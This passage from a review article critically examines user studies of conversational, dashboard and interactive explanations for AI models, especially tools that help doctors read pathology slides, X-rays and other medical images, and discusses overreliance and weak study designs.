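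The filter can't catch this problem because it takes only the text of an answer as input and checks whether it is true in general. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove answers that strayed from the explanation under discussion. Three annotators judged 83% of EMCEE's sampled answers factually correct, compared with 72% for LLaVA-1.5. However, the sample had only 30 answers per system, and many of the questions were general, such as how Grad-CAM produces a heatmap.

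Participants also asked 103 questions, out of 358, that went beyond the explanation on the screen, and EMCEE had no way to find the answers to some of them. One person asked how the image should be classified if important parts of the animal were blocked. EMCEE can only generate a guess, whereas Yun's painting page would cover those parts and run the classifier again.

Some designs base the text on measurements. A chat assistant can run an explanation tool on the model and describe the result, and agents such as MAIA run experiments before they answer. The description may still misstate the result, so the tool should show the numbers too. A stricter design requires the model to compute its output from the explanation, as concept bottleneck models do with named concepts.

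### Conversation compared with a dashboard

Measured results do not guarantee that people use the text well. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) gave 306 people ten loan applications, each with 11 facts about the applicant. Participants first decided alone whether each applicant was creditworthy. After seeing advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time, they could change their decision.

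One group received no explanation. A second had a dashboard with five explanation tools in separate tabs. A third reached the same tools through a chat with buttons, and a fourth used a version of this chat that guided participants back to the facts they had considered important. The fifth group typed questions to an assistant based on GPT-4, which chose a tool, ran it and explained the result.

The study measured appropriate reliance with two shares, which cover only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed:

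$\text{RAIR} = \dfrac{\text{switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{person wrong at first, AI right}}, \qquad \text{RSR} = \dfrac{\text{kept their own right answer}}{\text{person right at first, AI wrong}}$

Someone who always followed the AI would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat with buttons | Guided chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
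| Final agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched to right advice (RAIR) | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own right answer (RSR) | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Decision accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

All four interfaces made people agree with the AI more often, but none significantly improved their decisions. With the GPT-4 chat, people who were right at first and received wrong advice usually gave up their own answer. Chat users were also worse than the other groups with explanations at identifying which facts mattered most to the model, although the assistant used the same tools. They spent almost three times as long as people without explanations and did no better than if they had accepted all of the AI's advice, which was right 70% of the time.

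The exact size of the effect is uncertain because, with ten applications, each participant could receive wrong advice only about three times. The team added the GPT-4 chat as a follow-up after registering its plan for the other groups, so the chat results need confirmation.

The more recent *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) appears to provide that confirmation. In the study, 57 people with some AI experience checked 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The AI was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. Participants had no explanation, a dashboard, or a chat based on the language model Llama 3.1 that used the same explanation tools. Average trust was almost the same with the chat (4.23) and the dashboard (4.20). People reportedly kept their own right answer 57% of the time without explanations,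 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the chat.

But the averages and standard deviations of all four reliance measures in the drone paper match those of the loan study's corresponding groups to the second decimal, as do all five test statistics. The only averages that differ are those for decision accuracy with the two interfaces (74% for the dashboard and 71% for the chat). The two studies had different tasks and very different numbers of participants, and the drone paper does not cite the loan study. Its reliance results therefore can't count as independent evidence. Its accuracy results also need an explanation, because they are reported with the same test statistic as the loan study's.

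Neither study concerns images, and the percentages are unlikely to carry over to image models. Loan applications and drone data consist of facts with names and values, which a chat assistant can repeat. With a photograph, the assistant must first name what a region shows, which it can get wrong. People can also check some statements about a photograph by looking at it. The risk that smooth text makes wrong advice easier to accept may well carry over, and an experiment with X-rays, described below, found signs of it.

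### Showing three charts in sequence or together

*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) tested the order of explanations in DashAI, a program for training models without writing code. The 20 participants, half of them novices, worked with three charts of a model for tabular data, not images. The first shows how the prediction changes as one feature varies. The second ranks features by how much worse the model performs when their values are shuffled. The third breaks a single prediction into contributions from each feature.

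Ten people created and studied the charts one after another, and the other ten created all three before studying them together. Satisfaction did not differ significantly (U = 38, p = 0.38). If each person in one group is compared with each person in the other, a U of 38 means that one group was more satisfied in 62 of the 100 pairs, counting ties as half. No difference would give a U of 50. The sample of 20 people was too small to tell whether the order matters.

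At least 80% of participants completed each task, and novices tended to rate the explanations more highly than experts did. The study did not measure whether either order led to better decisions. For image tools, it mainly raises the question of whether people should study a heatmap before a chart or sentence appears beside it. Showing every format at once did not help in the experiment by Alipour and colleagues.

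### Pairing an answer with a region of a document

Indrehus, Duric and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, present CoExVQA, a model that ties a text answer to a part of the image. The user asks a question about a scanned page, such as "What is the name of the University?" The model first produces a heatmap of relevant areas, then draws a rectangle where it expects the answer to be. It crops the page to the rectangle and reads only that part:

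$\hat{y} = \text{Dec}\left(\text{Enc}(M(x, b), q)\right)$

Here *x* is the page, *b* the rectangle and *q* the question. *M* crops the page, *Enc* turns the crop and the question into numbers, and *Dec* generates the answer $\hat{y}$. Text elsewhere on the page can influence where the rectangle goes, but it can't enter the answer directly. A user can therefore compare the answer with the words inside the rectangle. In one example, the rectangle is in the right place and contains 10,596, but the model answers 10,646.

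To test the heatmap, the team erased the patches that both the heatmap and a separate document-search model marked as relevant. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 17.5%. When they erased the other patches instead, it rose to 35.7%. The model therefore depends on the areas it highlights. However, limiting the model to part of the page lowers its accuracy. On a larger collection of documents, CoExVQA answered 61% of questions exactly right, compared with 80% for a similar model that reads the whole page.

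Seventeen people then judged six answers, four right and two wrong, with the page, heatmap and rectangle in view. They accepted 88% of the right answers and 9% of the wrong ones. For six more questions, they did not see the model's answer and had to find it themselves using the highlighting. They succeeded 88% of the time when the model had been right and 15% when it had been wrong.

Indrehus and colleagues conclude that the explanations help people verify answers without creating false confidence. The difference between right and wrong answers is large, but the study had no group without explanations, and participants could read the page for themselves, so they might have spotted the mistakes anyway. Each part also included only two wrong answers, so one unusually obvious mistake could have had a large effect. The success rate of 15% may be low because a misplaced rectangle misdirected people,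 or because they followed the instruction to rely on the highlighting.

Participants found the rectangle more useful than the heatmap. They rated the rectangle 6 out of 7 for helping them verify answers, and the heatmap 3.7 for matching where they would have looked.

### When a second format adds information

A second format adds information if it tends to look different when the model is right and when it is wrong. Participants in the document study considered the explanation sufficient for 90% of the right answers and 29% of the wrong ones. For a model that is right 70% of the time, an explanation that seems sufficient would then raise the chance that the answer is right to 88%:

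$\dfrac{0.7 \times 0.90}{0.7 \times 0.90 + 0.3 \times 0.29} \approx 0.88$

If an explanation seemed equally sufficient for right and wrong answers, the chance would stay at 70%. Any extra willingness to accept the answer would then come from persuasion.

One way to add information is to check the text against the picture. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) does this for people who can't see the picture, such as a blind person asking a vision-language model about a photograph. In one example, the model wrongly says it is noon in a photograph, citing a clock and the shadows.

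The first score measures how much of the explanation is true of the picture. GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes/no questions and answers them from the picture. The score is the share answered yes, here 0.50. The second score measures how well the text rules out other answers. A language model gives a probability of 0.98 that the text supports "noon", but also 0.72 for "afternoon", the right answer. Dividing 0.98 by the sum of the probabilities for all the options gives a score of 0.57. The product of the two scores is about 0.29, a sign that the explanation is weak.

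Showing people this product made them 11.1 percentage points more accurate at judging the model's answers and reduced their belief in wrong answers by 15.4 points. But the scores compare the explanation with the picture, not with the model's computation. In the main tests, the models answered first and explained afterwards, so an explanation could describe the picture accurately and still omit what the answer depended on. The product also did not help with GPT-4o's answers to questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs, where it was slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

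*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared text, heatmaps and both together in an experiment with 85 doctors and medical students. Each judged 80 chest X-rays with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. A model generated the text to support its own suggested diagnosis, even when that diagnosis was wrong. When the advice was wrong, people who saw only text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw only a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both.

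Over all cases, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly among the four versions, including advice with no explanation. Three radiologists had rated how medically correct each explanation was. When better explanations accompanied right advice and poorer ones accompanied wrong advice, text and heatmap together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over advice alone. When this pairing was reversed, people generally did better without any explanation. Participants could not tell which format helped them most. They ranked text alone first on average and thought the AI with heatmaps was less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate.

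## Studies with doctors reading medical images

Medical images are a demanding test for interactive explanations because doctors know enough to question a model's output, and a wrong answer can have serious consequences for them and their patients. The paper on the mammography neuron system reported no user evaluation, but other teams have watched doctors use such tools on real cases and measured the results.

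### Searching for similar tissue with SMILY

*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) presents SMILY, a search tool for pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples. A pathologist who is unsure about a prostate sample often looks for similar samples from earlier patients. SMILY turns an image of the sample into an embedding of 128 numbers and shows the stored images with the closest embeddings, along with their diagnoses. It does not suggest a diagnosis for the new sample.

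The closest images may be similar in ways that don't matter, for example because they contain the same kind of background tissue. SMILY therefore has three controls:

- **Region.** The pathologist crops the image, for instance to a single gland, and the crop becomes the new query.
- **Examples.** The pathologist pins search results that show the right feature. SMILY averages their embeddings and searches with the average, ignoring the original image.
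- **Concepts.** The pathologist moves a slider to get more or less of a named concept, such as fused glands.

To build the sliders, two pathologists marked which concepts appeared in 100 images. For each concept, a simple classifier found the boundary that best separated the embeddings of images with the concept from those of random images without it. The concept's direction *V* points straight across this boundary. With only 20 labelled images, the direction was already close to the one from the full set (a cosine similarity of about 0.9). The slider setting *s* moves the query *q* along this direction:

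$q' = q + sV$

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the query was (4, 1) and the direction for fused glands was (−2, 4). A setting of +0.5 would move the query to (3, 3), and −0.5 would move it to (5, −1). The table shows how far three stored images are from each query.

| Stored image | Embedding | Slider at 0 | Slider at +0.5 | Slider at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
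| B | (3, 4) | 3.2 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| C | (5, 0) | 1.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 |

Image A is the best match at first. Moving the slider up makes B the best match, and moving it down makes C the best match. If the pathologist pinned A and B instead, the new query would be their average, (3.5, 3). Both methods change the query, and therefore which images the user finds, but the network and the stored embeddings stay the same.

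The negative direction caused some confusion. When pathologists searched for less of the concept "fused glands", they expected images of separate glands, but the search sometimes returned tissue with no glands. The team fixed this by training the direction on images of fused glands against images of the opposite concept.

### Whether the controls do what they should

In the first evaluation, pathologists rated from 1 to 7 how strongly a requested feature appeared in the search results, without knowing which results came from a refined search. Cropping raised the average rating from 2.8 to 5.3, pinned examples from 2.8 to 4.6, and sliders from 2.6 to 5.4. Sliders increased the requested concept in 99% of cases, but pinned examples did so in only 82%, partly because a pinned image also brings in all its other features.

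Another pathologist, who saw the sliders' results without the concept names, identified most of the concepts correctly, but for fused glands also named three others. In later use, that slider's highest setting sometimes returned images of harmless connective tissue, whose small dots look like heavily fused glands. A slider can therefore change more than the medical concept it is named after.

*SCALE* (2026) offers similar evidence for a newer method, which edits the tissue image so that users can see how a model's prediction changes. Pathologists compared edited images with the originals and picked the edited one as closer to the requested change in 58 of 60 assessments. This shows that the change is visible but, as with the edited faces in the smile experiments, not that it was the only change. The assessments also did not measure whether the edits help anyone reach a diagnosis.

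### What 12 pathologists did with SMILY

In the second evaluation, 12 pathologists with 1 to 20 years of experience each read six prostate images that other pathologists had previously disagreed about. Participants used SMILY for three images and a conventional interface, which showed a ranked grid of similar images without the controls, for the other three. The comparison therefore concerns the controls and not the value of image search. SMILY also had a few other features, such as filtering by diagnosis, which could account for part of any difference.

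| Rating from 1 to 7 | Conventional | SMILY | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 3.7 | 4.7 | 0.025 |
| Effort | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.034 |
| Trust in the tool's capability | 4.7 | 6.0 | 0.01 |
| Trust in its benevolence | 2.6 | 5.8 | < 0.001 |
| Help with thinking through the diagnosis | 3.4 | 5.0 | 0.003 |
| Willingness to use it in practice | 2.7 | 5.6 | 0.001 |

All 12 preferred SMILY, and seven of them "totally". Yet diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the interfaces (p = 0.55), nor did the doctors' confidence in their diagnoses (p = 0.7). Cai and colleagues describe this as no loss in accuracy. It is not a gain either, and the study is too small to rule out a loss. There were 36 readings with each interface. If doctors were right about 70% of the time with both, and the readings were independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference would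 be

$1.96 \times \sqrt{\dfrac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{36}} \approx 0.21$

or 21 percentage points. The team acknowledges that detecting subtle differences would take a full clinical trial.

The doctors used the controls to investigate why the search had returned a surprising image, which was not the main use the designers had intended. They guessed what the algorithm had picked up, cropped out the suspected gland and searched again. If the odd results disappeared, that gland had probably caused them.

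Doctors also refined their searches to tell the algorithm's errors from their own. One pathologist, whose search kept returning images of a precancerous condition they had not seen in the sample, said, "Now I'm questioning myself." Removing a possibly distracting feature and repeating the search is a reasonable way to investigate, but it shows only which features affect the results. If the precancerous images disappear after a crop, the doctor still has to decide whether the removed tissue was a distraction or evidence they had overlooked.

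Some doctors also used the search results to judge how likely a diagnosis was, and felt reassured when repeated refinement produced more images with the diagnosis they suspected. This reasoning can be circular. Gland fusion is a key difference between grade 3 and grade 4 prostate cancer, so raising the Fused Glands slider will tend to bring up more grade 4 images whatever the patient's actual grade. One participant worried about this, and Cai and colleagues list confirmation bias as a risk. They suggest that the tool could show refinements the user has not tried, or alert the user when a refinement adds evidence for a different diagnosis.

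### Finding dividing cells with NaviPath

SMILY starts from an image that the doctor has already chosen. Before that, a pathologist must find the parts worth examining in a whole slide of tissue, which can have several billion pixels. *Augmenting Pathologists with NaviPath* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that helps pathologists find mitoses, which are dividing cells that are tiny and rare. The number of mitoses helps doctors judge how aggressive a tumour is.

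NaviPath marks areas at three levels, which match how pathologists zoom in. The largest boxes are about 2.5 mm wide, the boxes inside them are 0.4 mm wide, and the smallest, at 0.06 mm, mark single suspicious cells. Doctors can use sliders to set how much the ranking depends on cell density, the estimated chance of finding mitoses, and the number of mitoses the AI has detected. Another slider sets the detection sensitivity. For each suspicious cell, a card shows the AI's probability, its confidence level and a heatmap.

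The 15 participants, 13 of whom were still in specialist training, each examined one slide with NaviPath and a different one with a plain viewer. In the table, precision is the share of reported cells that were mitoses, and recall is the share of mitoses that were reported. The AI's scores cover the areas participants visited with NaviPath.

| Average | Plain viewer | NaviPath | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
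| Precision | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Recall | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Time per slide | 10 min 27 s | 13 min 8 s | |
| Mitoses in the areas visited, per second | 0.012 | 0.028 | |

Participants were much more accurate with NaviPath than with the plain viewer. They took almost three minutes longer per slide, though this difference was not significant (p = 0.09). "Efficiency" was the number of mitoses per second in the areas they visited, whether or not they noticed them. It more than doubled because NaviPath directed them to areas with about seven times as many mitoses.

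Participants' routes across the slides also became more alike with NaviPath. On one slide, three people using the plain viewer took routes that barely overlapped, and all missed a piece of tissue containing many mitoses. Two of the three people who used NaviPath on that slide examined that tissue.

These are benefits of AI assistance, and the study can't show how much the interactive controls or the explanations added, because nobody used the same recommendations without them. Participants usually set the ranking sliders only once, partly because moving a slider sometimes changed nothing. Four participants ignored the written explanations and followed the ranking numbers. The explanation cards scored 5.9 out of 7 for usefulness but took more effort than any other feature. On average, participants did better than the AI alone, which suggests that their judgement added something, but the difference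 was not significant.

Gu and colleagues also note that doctors who look only where the AI directs them will miss what it misses, but checking the whole slide saves them little work. All the slides came from dogs with mammary tumours, so the results may not carry over to other tissue. They may also not apply to experienced pathologists.

### Stepping through and questioning chest X-rays

Doctors are also known to miss findings on chest X-rays. They may stop looking after spotting one disease, or concentrate on the organ that fits the patient's symptoms. *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* (Dayanandan and Lall, 2025) presents an interface that takes the doctor through the airway, lungs, heart and diaphragm in turn, enlarging each region and showing the AI's findings there. How much of the image it shows depends on the disease, because a fracture is easier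 to see close up, while an enlarged heart can be recognized only by comparing it with the width of the chest.

Dayanandan and Lall showed mock-ups to 16 clinicians, none of them radiologists. Those who already read X-rays region by region liked having the same steps on the screen. One who didn't said there was no time to go through every image exhaustively. This is a problem for the design, because it could most help doctors who skip the steps. Dayanandan and Lall suggest that the approach can improve accuracy and efficiency, but they did not measure either.

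Other tools let the doctor ask questions. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, trained a model on 100,000 written chains of reasoning and about 500,000 follow-up questions and answers about, for example, where a lesion is. Two radiologists tested its written reasoning on ten X-rays. With it, they read abnormal X-rays and finished the reports in about 2.5 minutes, down from about 5.5.

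The radiologists had already read each X-ray twice before they saw the reasoning, and they also received a finished report to edit. For normal X-rays, where hospital software already fills in a standard report, the AI saved almost no time. This suggests the time saved came largely from having less to write. The test did not measure diagnostic accuracy or what the follow-up questions added.

*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) compared radiologists writing free-text reports, filling in a structured form, and correcting a form that an AI had already filled in. The form alone made them more efficient but did not change their accuracy, which rose only with the AI's help. Faster reporting is therefore poor evidence that an explanation helped.

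The same caution applies to *NV-Reason-CT* (2026). Readers of three-dimensional CT scans reported taking 13 minutes with AI text and an editable report, and 26 minutes without them. They mostly agreed that the reasoning was correct, but gave an average rating of only 2.6 out of 5 when asked whether the AI had found something they had missed. The paper calls these results preliminary and leaves diagnostic accuracy and safety to later studies.

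A model may answer questions about X-rays without using the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested several systems on 2,548 yes/no questions. One answered "yes" whatever the image showed. Four others did use the image, but when the researchers swapped it for an X-ray with the opposite finding, they gave the same answer to about half of the questions they had first answered correctly. On a balanced set of 200 cases, the systems scored between 50% and 73%, while two radiologists scored 86% and 82%. A doctor could check an answer quickly by asking the same question about another patient's X-ray.

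### Separating the explanation from the advice

AI advice can improve a diagnosis even without an explanation, so to measure what an explanation adds, researchers need to compare doctors who get the same advice with and without the explanation. Many studies don't make this comparison. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists judged 912 images without heatmaps and then again with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and reading time fell by about a quarter, which the paper attributes to the heatmaps. But the radiologists were seeing the images for the second time, and the heatmaps also showed them where the AI had found something.

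Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI*, present a tool they call interactive. According to AuntMinnie's *Explainable artificial intelligence elevates prostate MRI reads*, software from the same team lays a coloured map over the scan and explains its prediction using the standard features radiologists use to grade prostate lesions. The review *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* reports that the interactive model had an AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case) of 0.89, and that non-experts read scans 58 seconds faster with it. The same review describes another study in which AI support raised readers' average AUC from 0.84 to 0.88 and cut reading time by 21%, so gains in speed or accuracy don't show that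 the explanation was what helped.

A better design has three conditions. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists graded photographs of the retina first unaided, then with the model's prediction and confidence, and finally with boxes added around the areas that contributed most to the prediction. The difference between the last two conditions might be due to the explanation, although practice could also contribute if everyone does them in the same order. Three of the six ophthalmologists also co-wrote the paper.

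Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 radiologists to groups, which avoids the problem of practice. Each radiologist received 20 cases with images and a short description. One group had no help. The other groups received GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or step-by-step reasoning.

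| Advice | Cases in which the AI's first choice was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 15 of 20 | +5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses | 13 of 20 | +2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | +12.2 points |

Only step-by-step reasoning brought a significant gain over no help, and it also beat the diagnosis alone by 7.2 points (p = 0.04). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors spot the AI's errors. But the step-by-step advice was also right most often, and the three formats rank in the same order in both columns, so the gain may come from more accurate advice. One more correct diagnosis in 20 cases adds 5 points to the score of a doctor who follows the advice. Giving every group the same diagnoses would have ruled out this explanation. The explanations were also static, so the experiment didn't test what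 doctors would gain from asking questions.

None of these studies compared static and interactive explanations of the same AI advice and measured doctors' accuracy, time and overreliance together. SMILY's comparison best isolates the effect of the interactive controls, but the tool gives no diagnosis for doctors to rely on too much. The skin-condition experiment by Furby and colleagues measured accuracy, but let doctors choose whether to move the sliders.

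Many studies ask doctors for their opinions rather than testing their decisions. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, explanations made radiologists more willing to adopt an AI system for judging how far lung cancer has spread. Willingness to use a system, like liking or trusting it, doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* found only ten studies in its field that included an assessment by experts or readers, and three that evaluated clinical usefulness. It recommends measuring confidence alongside accuracy, reading time and error detection.

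### Wrong advice, time pressure and difficult cases

Overreliance, which was common among users of the bird classifier, also affects experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

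An average can hide large differences between doctors. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected lesions. The researchers set the boxes by hand to imitate an AI that makes mistakes. All three recognised more of the correctly marked lesions when the boxes were visible. In 24 other images, either the only lesion had no box or a healthy spot had one. On these, one radiologist's correct answers fell from 15 to 4 with the boxes visible, while the other two radiologists' stayed at 19 and 17. A study of three radiologists can show that one depends heavily on the boxes, but not how common such dependence is.

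The boxes also slowed reading by an average of 4.9 seconds, as the radiologists spent longer on the lesions and looked at more of the lungs. This is a large increase, since reading typically takes 4 to 10 seconds without the boxes. SMILY's controls take much longer to use, with a median of 86 seconds for a round of pinning examples and 15 seconds for a slider adjustment. Participants had an hour and a half for six images. *Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), based on work with eight pathologists, similarly concludes that guidance must be worth the extra effort it requires. The PET-CT study suggests varying the depth of an explanation with the complexity of the case. A doctor could then ignore the controls for a routine image and use them when a diagnosis is in doubt.

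A tool's benefit is also hardest to measure on difficult cases. Pathologists had labelled SMILY's images differently, so the correct labels were open to dispute. Easy images have reliable answers, but doctors get most of them right without help, so a tool can improve accuracy only slightly. A trial would need many difficult cases with a firm diagnosis, for example from later tests or the course of the disease.
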